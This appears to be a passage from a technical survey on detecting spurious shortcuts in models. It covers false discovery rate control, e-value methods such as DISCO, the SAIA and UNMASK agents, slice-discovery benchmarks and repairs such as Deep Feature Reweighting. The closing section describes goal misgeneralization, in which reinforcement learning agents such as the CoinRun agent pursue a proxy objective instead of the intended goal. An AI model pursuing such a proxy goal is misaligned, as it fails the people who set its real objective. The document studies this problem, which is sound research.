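| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.02500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.03750 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.04375 | No | No |
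| 8 | 0.700 | 0.05000 | No | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the rule accepts the first four, including the third. Without a correction, six would pass. A stricter method, which limits the chance of even one false finding, would compare every p-value with 0.05/8 = 0.00625 and accept only the first. On MNLI, where UNMASK tested 172 patterns against three labels, the largest p-value that passed was 0.00399.

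The rule limits false correlations but doesn't filter out real ones that are harmless. "Awful" really does correlate with negative reviews, so it counts as a true discovery. The 5% limit is an average over many searches, so a single search can exceed it.

### When the search adapts to its results

Benjamini-Hochberg needs a complete list of tests, but an automated search may decide what to test next as it goes. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches are wrong in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They had language models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and tested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. Averaged over the tasks, each search method that relied on a language model's own judgment had an estimated false discovery rate of about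 0.4 or more. In one version of the recipe task, asking the model about its behavior gave 7.5 patterns per run, of which one held up.

Their method, DISCO, measures evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the suspected pattern doesn't exist, so a large value is evidence that it does. It resembles the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting that the pattern is real. A p-value $p$ can be converted with

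$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If a second batch of queries also gives 0.01, the combined e-value is 5 × 5 = 25. Multiplying the p-values themselves would not give a valid p-value.

To choose which of $K$ patterns to report, one sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first $k$, for the largest $k$ with

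$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For 20 patterns and $\alpha=0.1$, four of them pass if each has an e-value of at least 50. This rule works however the patterns are related, but $K$, the number of patterns, must be set in advance. A researcher who allowed for 100 patterns and ended up testing 20 would need e-values of at least 250 for the same four to pass. DISCO uses the number of patterns actually tested.

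This could invalidate the guarantee, because an agent that sees the results can influence how many patterns it tests, for instance by stopping when a false one looks strong. DISCO's guarantee therefore depends on four conditions:

- The search stops testing a pattern once its e-value reaches a preset limit or it has gone through a preset number of rounds.
- When choosing what to test next, the agent doesn't see the target model's outputs, only a broad range for each pattern's e-value.
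- The distribution of p-values for a pattern that doesn't exist is known.
- The target model is fixed and has no memory of earlier queries.

Madras and colleagues prove that under these conditions

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le \alpha E_A+\bar K P_H.$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability that a nonexistent pattern reaches the e-value limit, $E_A$ is the largest average e-value such a pattern can have if it stays below the limit, and $\bar K$ is the maximum number of patterns the budget allows. For example, if $\alpha=0.1$, $E_A=0.8$, $\bar K=30$ and $P_H=0.001$, the bound is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. Running the final selection at $\alpha=0.0875$ instead lowers the bound to 0.10. The experiments used a second version of the guarantee, calculated after each run, which should hold about 97% of the time on average.

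The table compares several methods at a target rate of 0.1. "Confirmed" is the average number of reported patterns that the new queries confirmed per run.

| Method | Text: confirmed | Text: FDR | Images: confirmed | Images: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, own judgment | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Same agent, then e-value selection | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Repeated testing, $K$ fixed in advance | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
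| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Accept any e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found the most confirmed patterns of the methods with a guarantee. The last method has no guarantee and exceeded its target rate on simulated data, but it did about as well as DISCO on these tasks. Much of the benefit here may therefore come from testing each pattern repeatedly with new queries.

A confirmed pattern is not necessarily a shortcut. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that it may hold only for the kind of prompts the agent wrote. Those prompts may also differ in several ways at once. The recipe task comes closest to a counterfactual edit, because it compares requests for the same dish in two languages.

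### An agent that experiments on images

SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, applies a similar approach to image classifiers. The agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can run code. It can look up the real images that score highest for a class, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and run the classifier on all of them. It proposes features that might affect the score, tests them and states a conclusion.

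A second stage checks the conclusion. Another copy of the language model writes ten image descriptions that should get high scores if the conclusion is right and ten that should get low scores, and an image generator produces the pictures. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent gets the results and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bears. The agent can repeat this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

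To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 classifiers with known preferences, covering 18 kinds of feature. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when a chosen feature is missing. A bird classifier, for example, might give its full score only to birds on a beach. The researchers can check SAIA's conclusions against these built-in preferences, but the preferences may be easier to isolate than a shortcut that a network learned from data.

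The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 newly generated images for which the agent's description correctly predicts a high or low response. If it is right about nine of the ten expected high scores and seven of the ten expected low ones, the score is 0.8. SAIA's scores rose over the rounds and were higher than those of three alternatives, including MAIA, an earlier agent that doesn't check its conclusions. However, SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass a very similar test, so some of this improvement comes from the procedure itself. SAIA's advantage was smaller in a separate comparison, where GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true preference. For strong preferences, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59 to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

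Five other classifiers required two features at once, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both features for four of them. For another five classifiers, either feature was enough, and SAIA identified both for only one. MAIA never identified both. Classifiers that accept either feature are hard for any method that edits one feature at a time, because each edit makes the edited feature seem irrelevant. Changing a wooden beach bench to metal doesn't lower the score because the bench is still on a beach, and moving it to a park doesn't lower the score because it is still wooden.

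SAIA also examined two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. The researchers then checked SAIA's conclusions on real images. Each cell gives the average score with the feature, then the average score without it.

| Model and object | Suspected feature | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
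| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at an angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference went in the same direction in both kinds of image, but its size often varied between them. The comparisons are also between different pictures, and pedestrians on a crosswalk may simply be easier to see. A stronger test would edit a single picture to paint a crosswalk under a pedestrian or erase an existing crosswalk.

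The image generator can also mislead the agent. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always produced a man, which makes it harder to tell whether a tie detector prefers men. SAIA still found the detector's preference for men when the researchers deliberately made the generator favor one gender, but it needed more rounds when the generator also favored men. SAIA did worse on preferences that run against stereotypes, such as a tie detector that favors women. The researchers suggest that the language model may be biased toward confirming its existing expectations.

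### When an edit changes too much or too little

A language model asked to edit one feature of a text often changes others, such as grammar and tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing models that score written responses, accounts for these side effects by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a response scores 5, the feature contributes 2 points, and any rewriting adds 1 point by improving the grammar. Removing the feature gives 5 - 2 + 1 = 4, so the feature seems to be worth only 1 point. If a second rewrite puts the feature back and the grammar stays improved, the score is 6. Comparing the two rewrites gives 6 - 4 = 2, the correct value. This works only if removing the feature and putting it back have the same side effects.

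UNMASK compares the edited text with the original, so its results include any such side effects. It also removes all the known patterns in an example together. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The second says that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". A single edit removed four patterns by deleting "all" twice from the first sentence and changing the second to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". $\Delta p$ therefore measures the patterns' combined effect, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper limit on each pattern's effect. On CivilComments, a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time rejected one of the ten patterns that BERT had seemed to use. But if either of two patterns is enough for the model, as with the wooden bench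 on the beach, removing them one at a time would miss both.

The same edit also changed too little. The edited sentence still denies that the temples can be pagodas, but the code for negation looks for "can't" and not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, a test that uses edits like this underestimates its reliance. GPT-4o had instructions not to swap listed words for synonyms, but the program can only check for the words in its list.

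Some features can't be written as a true-or-false test. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and style as examples, so UNMASK would probably miss a shortcut like the one for music in film reviews. The candidates also depend on the model that proposes them, though perhaps only slightly. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o in the search, it proposed nine of the ten original patterns, and eight of its own top ten closely matched the originals.

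A line of code usually can't confirm that an edit to an image worked. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still calls generating valid edits "a challenging inverse problem", and tries to make it easier by splitting a model's representation of an image into separate components. To remove a chest drain, the editor would have to fill in the lung behind the tube without adding or removing any sign of collapse. Checking this would take a radiologist, or a classifier that doesn't itself rely on drains.

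## Scores against labeled groups and what they leave untested

A detector may suggest dozens of features to check, and checking a single edited X-ray can require a radiologist. To learn which detectors are worth that effort, researchers test them on datasets whose groups are already labeled. They score each detector in three ways: how far the examples it picks out overlap with the true group, whether it names the spurious feature correctly, and the model's worst-group accuracy after retraining on the groups the detector found.

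### What the three scores measure

The usual measure of overlap is precision-at-10. A slice discovery method ranks the test examples by how strongly they belong to each of its slices. For every true group $S_i$, one looks for the discovered slice whose ten top-ranked examples, $T_j$, contain the most members of the group. The score is the average over the $m$ true groups:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\frac{|T_j\cap S_i|}{10}.$$

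If the best slice for blond men has nine blond men in its top ten, the score for that group is 90%.

Scoring a method by its best slice favors methods that return many slices. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the images and a method fills its slices at random. A single slice would score 10% on average, but the best of five would score about 22% and the best of 25 about 32%. Methods that cluster only the model's errors also score higher by chance. In the earlier example, a minority group made up 1% of the images but 17% of the errors, so ten random images would score 1% on average and ten random errors 17%.

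Precision-at-10 also leaves out every image ranked below the top ten. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, 53% of the top-ranked images belonged to the right minority group, but only 5% of all images in the matching slices did.

AUROC scores the whole ranking as the probability that a random member of the group ranks above a random non-member. For a rare group, it can make a ranking look better than it is. If 20 of 2,000 images belong to the group, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average of 99 of the other 1,980 images rank above each member. Someone who looked only at the top 20 images might not see any from the group.

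A correct name is closer to what a developer needs, but scoring names requires deciding which ones count as correct. For example, "bamboo" fairly describes one kind of land background in Waterbirds, but it would count as wrong in a strict comparison with the label "land".

Worst-group accuracy after retraining is the least direct of the three, because it depends on the repair method as well as the detector. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to sort training images into groups according to B2T's keywords, then retrained with group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.0% and 89.9% when they used the true group labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the true labels explains the lower scores, but the differences are also smaller than the variation between training runs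 with true labels. Under either explanation, we can't use worst-group accuracy to tell very good groups from perfect ones.

The score doesn't penalize false findings either. Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" and retrained on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for "man" alone. They present this as an advantage, since nobody has to remove bad keywords before retraining. But it also means that a method can score high even when half the keywords it lists are wrong.

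### Domino's evaluation framework

Before 2022, researchers mostly judged slice discovery methods by looking at a few slices or by testing them on a handful of datasets. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each consisting of a dataset, a model and one or more known slices on which the model does badly. The data were photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, chest X-rays, and 12-second recordings of brain activity. To create the slices, they altered the data in one of three ways:

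- For a rare slice, they kept few examples of some subclass, so that it made up 1 to 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the class had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute.
- For a mislabeled slice, they gave 1 to 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

Only the correlation slices concern shortcuts. If the class and the attribute each occur in half of the examples, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of examples follow the usual pairing, and 0.2 means that 60% do.

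The researchers then trained a model on each dataset and kept the setting only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere. A trained model may have other weaknesses, and finding one would not raise a method's score. So the researchers also created settings with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the known slice occur at random.

Domino recovered the known slice in 36% of the settings, where recovery means that its precision exceeded a set threshold. No earlier method did so in more than 23%. Domino's descriptions did about equally well on all three kinds of slice. It ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 39.0% of mislabeled slices, 34.7% of rare slices and 41.0% of correlation slices.

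The 36% is an average over different problems, and Domino does not have an advantage on all of them. To compare the clustering steps alone, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every method the same embeddings. On rare and mislabeled slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of George, the next best. On correlation slices, the mixture model did worse than a much simpler baseline that groups examples by true label and predicted label, as in a confusion matrix, which gives four slices in a two-class task.

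The worked example at the start shows why random sampling from a confusion matrix cell can be hard to beat. A model made 395 errors on 10,000 images, and 300 of them were on images that broke the usual pairing. If both classes are alike, 76% of the images in each error cell belong to one minority group, so ten images drawn at random from that cell would score 76% without any clustering. This works only when the shortcut causes most of the errors. In the other example, where the minority group accounted for 17% of the errors, a random sample would score far lower and clustering could help. The confusion matrix also doesn't show what the images in a cell have in common.

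Results also depend on whether the predictions are simulated, which makes scoring easier, or come from trained models. On photographs with simulated predictions, CLIP embeddings gave a precision-at-10 of 0.570 for finding slices, 9 points better than embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images without text. With trained models, there was no difference between the two.

### Later comparisons of slices

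Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the 886 settings that are publicly available. The table shows precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Mislabeled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD did best on every kind of slice, but every method except Spotlight and PlaneSpot did worse on correlation slices than on the other two kinds. Yu and colleagues did not include the confusion-matrix baseline, which beat Domino on shortcuts, so it is unclear whether MCSD beats that baseline. They also report that MCSD's slices have the highest manifold compactness, but this result is less informative because MCSD explicitly maximizes compactness.

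Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with several earlier methods on concept bottleneck models trained with two different procedures. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 was 78% under one procedure and 83% under the other, compared with 72% and 62% for Domino and 22% and 18% for George. On CelebA, CB-SLICE scored 92% and 84%, and Domino scored 63% and 64%. But on a dataset of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, George matched CB-SLICE under one of the two procedures.

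These scores are not comparable with MCSD's. Domino scored 36.2% on Yu and colleagues' correlation slices, which come from CelebA, but over 60% on Konforti and colleagues' version of CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex and the minority groups were blond men and women with heavy makeup. CB-SLICE also had an advantage over the other methods because its concept labels included the spurious attribute and because it clustered only errors, which raises the score expected by chance.

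Kim and colleagues used AUROC to compare how well B2T and three other methods identify blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Just Train Twice ranked images by the classifier's confidence, and Domino ranked them by their membership in one of two slices per class. Failure Direction trained a linear classifier to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions in CLIP's embedding space, and ranked images by that classifier's output. B2T did much better than all three and came close to a perfect ranking.

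By this stage, however, B2T was using CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" or, for CelebA, "man" and "male", and was no longer using the model's errors. The AUROC therefore mainly reflects how well CLIP recognizes forests and men when given the right words. Being able to use CLIP this way is a benefit of naming a feature, but the comparison is weak evidence of how reliably each method would find an unfamiliar one.

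### A fixed repair for comparing groups

One way to make worst-group accuracy more informative about detection is to keep the repair the same and change only the groups. A common choice of repair is Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced. It leaves most of the network unchanged and retrains only the final layer:

1. Choose equal numbers of examples from every group.
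2. Run them through the network and record the activations $\phi(x)$ just before the final layer.
3. Fit new weights $w$ for the final layer by logistic regression.

For two classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, the new weights minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights. Suppose $\phi$ contains one number for the bird and one for the background. In the original Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so it gets a large weight. In a balanced set it matches only half of the time and carries no information about the label, so its weight shrinks toward zero.

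The repair therefore works only if the network has already learned the intended feature. If $\phi$ contained only the background, no choice of weights would help. The smallest group also limits the size of a balanced sample. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a sample balanced across its four groups has only 224 images.

### UNMASK's groups on CivilComments

Ravuru and Srivastava used this repair to test the groups that UNMASK found in CivilComments. Each verified pattern splits the comments into four groups, by whether they contain the pattern and whether they are toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava drew equal numbers of comments from the four groups, combined the samples for all patterns and retrained BERT's final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Hand-labeled groups gave 70.1% in an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, which Ravuru and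 Srivastava did not rerun. UNMASK's result varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the two results are best regarded as equal.

Three simpler ways of finding groups, followed by the same repair, did less well. One took the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information with a label,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{word},\text{label})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{label})},$$

which measures how much more often the word and the label occur together than they would by chance. Another took patterns that a language model proposed, without any statistical checks. Both reached about 65%, with large differences between runs. The strongest alternative applied UNMASK's statistical checks to single words and reached 68.2%.

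All ten words were insults, and none referred to any of the eight identities that define the groups. Retraining on them still raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points. So a detector can achieve almost half of UNMASK's improvement without finding any part of the shortcut the benchmark is meant to test.

UNMASK's patterns were also incomplete. Six of the ten contained words for identities, together covering Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ. UNMASK found no pattern for "male" or "female", although one pattern concerned racism and sexism in general. The remaining three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot". Worst-group accuracy also covers comments about men and women, so readers can't tell from the 71.8% that UNMASK missed two of the eight identities.

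### When another repair reverses the result

The ranking of the detectors also depends on the repair method. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the comparison with a product of experts. This method first trains a small model on the suspected patterns alone, then multiplies its probabilities by the main model's while the main model trains. If the small model already assigns a high probability of toxicity to comments that mention Muslims, the main model can reduce its training loss only a little by learning the same association. After training, the developer keeps only the main model.

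With this repair, UNMASK's groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, and the list of insults gave 69.3%. With UNMASK's patterns, the model was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, which reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more abuse. If so, UNMASK's groups scored lower partly because they captured more of the shortcut.

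No repair was best on every task either. For BERT trained on MNLI, a product of experts with extra weighting of the groups raised accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that word overlap is misleading. Deep Feature Reweighting brought no improvement on HANS, but it beat the same weighted product of experts by about 7 points on CivilComments.

### Scores side by side

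Only rows with the same letter come from the same comparison. An asterisk marks a figure that the researchers copied from another paper, so differences in training may have affected it. The year refers to the method.

| Set | Method | Year | Information used | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MCSD | 2025 | Losses, CLIP embeddings | Correlation slices from CelebA | Precision-at-10: 47.4% |
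| A | Domino | 2022 | Labels, predictions, CLIP embeddings | Same | 36.2% |
| B | CB-SLICE | 2026 | Class labels, concept labels including the background | Waterbirds, jointly trained concept bottleneck model | Precision-at-10: 83% |
| B | Domino | 2022 | Labels, predictions, CLIP embeddings | Same | 62% |
| C | B2T with group DRO | 2023 | Class labels, captions, CLIP | CelebA, hair color | Worst-group accuracy: 90.4% |
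| C | Just Train Twice | 2021 | Class labels | Same | 81.5%* |
| C | George | 2020 | Class labels, activations | Same | 54.9%* |
| C | Group DRO | 2019 | True group labels | Same | 90.0%* |
| D | UNMASK with Deep Feature Reweighting | 2026 | Class labels, two language models | CivilComments, BERT | Worst-group accuracy: 71.8% |
| D | Single words with the same repair | 2026 | Class labels, word counts | Same | 68.2% |
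| D | Deep Feature Reweighting | 2023 | Hand-labeled groups | Same | 70.1%* |

Even within set C, the methods differ in training as well as detection. Just Train Twice repeats the misclassified examples, while George and B2T use group DRO. The "information used" column also omits the labels researchers use to choose a method's settings.

### Group labels in the choice of settings

Most methods in set C need someone to choose settings such as the learning rate. Group labels can influence the final score through that choice, as they usually do for Just Train Twice. Kim and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for B2T's retraining by validation worst-group accuracy, but they don't specify whether they computed it with the true groups or the inferred ones.

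In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models to compare eight methods. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and kept the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labeled validation set. They then reran each with three random seeds and reported the best average. A poor choice of settings, even from carefully chosen ranges, could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%.

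That is the difference between good and bad settings, so it is the most that group labels could contribute. The loss from choosing settings without them is usually smaller and depends heavily on what replaces them. *Change is Hard* found that choosing by worst-class accuracy causes only a small loss on average, but it cites much larger losses from choosing by average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is probably a good substitute on CelebA, where nearly all the errors caused by relying on gender are in the blond class. It may work less well if a shortcut causes similar numbers of errors in every class.

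The composition of the validation set can also leak information, so Konforti and colleagues replaced the balanced validation set for Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues consider it a drawback that bFFHQ and BAR leave some groups out of validation, because current methods need those groups to choose their settings. But leaving groups out makes these datasets more realistic tests of detection before deployment.

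### Shortcuts that are easy to learn

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious feature is simple and a network learns it early in training. Many methods that infer groups depend on this. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when learning the feature takes longer. They built SpuCoSun, a dataset for recognizing four kinds of place, such as residential or recreational. They used an image generator to add objects that usually appeared with one kind of place, such as fruit and vegetables in residential scenes.

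The dataset had two versions. In one, the added object was always the same kind, such as a watermelon. In the other, it could be any of three kinds, such as a watermelon, a pumpkin or broccoli, which a network takes longer to learn as one category. The images were otherwise the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | One kind of object | Three kinds of object |
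|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing the groups | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With one kind of object, methods that inferred the groups did about as well as balancing the true groups. With three kinds, Just Train Twice fell 14 points behind balancing, and SPARE fell 8 points behind. EIIL was 4 points behind, although its accuracy did not drop. Joshi and colleagues found that these methods put more minority examples in the majority group when the spurious feature was slower to learn, because the early model already relied partly on the intended feature. The researchers tuned every method with group labels, so the methods could do worse without those labels.

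SpuCoSun also has 16 groups, compared with four in Waterbirds and CelebA. Across the methods, the average gap between overall and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on the two older datasets and 18 on SpuCoSun. The datasets differ in other ways, so the number of groups may not be the only cause. But results on Waterbirds and CelebA probably make detection and repair look easier than they usually are.

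### Real weaknesses that count as mistakes

Yu and colleagues point out that scoring slices against existing metadata credits a method only for finding what someone has labeled. In their CivilComments experiment, for example, MCSD returned a slice of toxic comments on which the classifier's accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 61.2% for toxic comments overall. They had ChatGPT compare ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments, then checked its answer themselves. The comments in the slice mostly expressed positive attitudes toward minority groups, which the classifier seemed to treat as a sign that they were harmless.

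The usual groups for CivilComments record which identities a comment mentions, not its attitude toward them. Scoring against those groups could therefore give MCSD little credit for this slice, even though the slice may reveal a shortcut. Similarly, CB-SLICE found that a bird classifier trained on Waterbirds relied on "medium size". That slice matches none of the labeled groups, and Konforti and colleagues could evaluate such slices only by inspecting them.

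Simulated predictions avoid the problem by removing all other weaknesses, but real models have many. Domino's framework also creates its correlations artificially, even for X-rays, by choosing which images to include. Real correlations often occur together. Patients with chest drains, for instance, have received treatment, so their lungs may look different as well. A detector that does well on one planted attribute may have trouble telling apart features that occur together.

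### Missing tests for false alarms

Every setting in Domino's framework contains a slice on which the model does badly, so the framework doesn't test whether a method can correctly report that there is no such slice. Precision-at-10 is also unaffected by slices that don't match a true group. A method that returned 20 slices, one of them correct, would get a perfect score for that group while giving the developer 19 false leads.

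Some published results partly test whether a method raises false alarms. CelebA's non-blond class has no small group that breaks a correlation with gender. B2T's highest keyword score for the class was 0.50, below the cutoff of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use when inferring groups, so B2T would correctly have reported nothing. MCSD always returns a slice, and for this class it returned women in photographs with a vintage look. Accuracy on that slice was 75.7%, compared with 98.2% for the whole class. This is a real weakness, but there is no evidence that a shortcut caused it.

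Kim and colleagues also ran B2T on publicly released classifiers trained with group DRO to reduce reliance on the shortcuts. "Man" no longer appeared among the keywords for blond people, nor "bamboo" among those for waterbirds. But the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, still far above the cutoff, so someone who had only the repaired classifier would get almost the same warning as before. That classifier may still rely on the background to some extent, or waterbirds in forests may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as branches that hide part of the bird.

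Research on a different kind of shortcut has included more systematic controls. In some benchmarks, a model can answer questions about images from the wording alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, trained a text-only language model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this for each fifth and compared the results with the model's score before training.

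| Benchmark | Gain from training on the questions |
|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | 13.1 points |
| MMStar (control) | 5.4 points |
| VideoMME | 4.1 points |
| MMMU | -0.7 points |

MMStar's designers selected its questions to require the image, so its gain serves as a control, indicating roughly what to expect when a benchmark has little to exploit. VideoMME gained 4.1 points, less than MMStar, so its gain is weak evidence of a shortcut.

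As a second control, Brown and colleagues compared removing suspicious questions with removing the same number at random. Filtering out 54% of VSI-Bench as suspicious widened the gap between one model's scores with and without images from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4 on average. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 found in 1,000 random removals. They consider the MMMU test weak, because that model's gap hardly changed on the filtered VSI-Bench either.

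Both controls would be easy to adapt for slice discovery. Researchers could run each detector on a model trained without the spurious correlation, as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. They could also compare each detector's slices with random sets of errors of the same size.

### No minority examples to find

Overlap scores require examples from the true group, so benchmarks nearly always include some. Even at the strongest correlation in Domino's framework, about 10% of examples fall outside the usual pairing when class and attribute are balanced. None of the slice scores above therefore applies to an archive in which every patient with pneumothorax has a drain and no other patient does.

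Existing scores could test this case. In Domino's framework, a method learns its slices from validation data and applies them to separate test data, so one could remove the minority examples from the validation data and keep them in the test data. Methods that need errors in the validation data would probably fail, but it would be useful to know how their performance declines as the minority examples become rarer. Marks and colleagues used a similar design for SHIFT, training on biographies without female professors or male nurses and testing on a balanced set.

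### Models that already know the answer

Detectors that rely on language models are also hard to assess on familiar benchmarks, because many papers describe the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the link between hair and gender in CelebA, and the negation words in MNLI. A language model trained on those papers could suggest the right feature without any evidence from the data. UNMASK's success in finding word overlap and negation in MNLI is therefore weaker evidence than the discovery of an unpublished shortcut would be. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with a second language model, but this doesn't remove the doubt, because both models may have been trained on the same papers.

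Their CivilComments results are some evidence against simple recall. A model repeating the published list of identities would probably have included "male" and "female" and would have had no reason to add frequent use of "you". But GPT-4o could still have known in general that toxicity classifiers react to religion and race.

Brown and colleagues separate a model's prior knowledge from what it learns from the test set by subtracting the model's score before training. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, yet training a text-only model on the questions brought almost no gain. The high score therefore probably reflects knowledge from earlier training. A similar test for a shortcut detector could give the language model only a description of the task and ask it to list likely spurious features. Finding a feature on that list wouldn't be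 evidence that the detector learned something from the data. Planting an arbitrary feature, such as the random black-and-white conversion that Parent and colleagues used to test SPELUNKA, avoids this problem because the model couldn't have learned from any paper which images would lose their color.

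## From shortcuts to proxy objectives in agents and reward models

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It can end up pursuing a proxy objective, a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. A proxy objective predicts reward in training just as a spurious feature predicts the label. A classifier that relies on chest drains gives wrong answers but doesn't act on them, whereas an agent acts to achieve its proxy objective.

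| Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|
| Label | Reward |
| Spurious feature | Proxy objective |
| Shortcut | Proxy objective that a given agent pursues |
| Minority group | Situations where the two goals recommend different actions |
| Worst-group accuracy | Reward earned in those situations |

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the situations in the fourth row exactly. Their units are levels, such as individual mazes in a game. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. A level does not distinguish the goals if

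$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

meaning that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level distinguishes them if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a set amount short of the best possible true reward.

Suppose we want a mouse to find cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner doesn't distinguish the two goals. Neither does a maze with the cheese on the only path to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner collects it on the way. So one can't always recognize the agent's equivalent of a minority group from the maze's layout alone, because it depends on what the agent would do.

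### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

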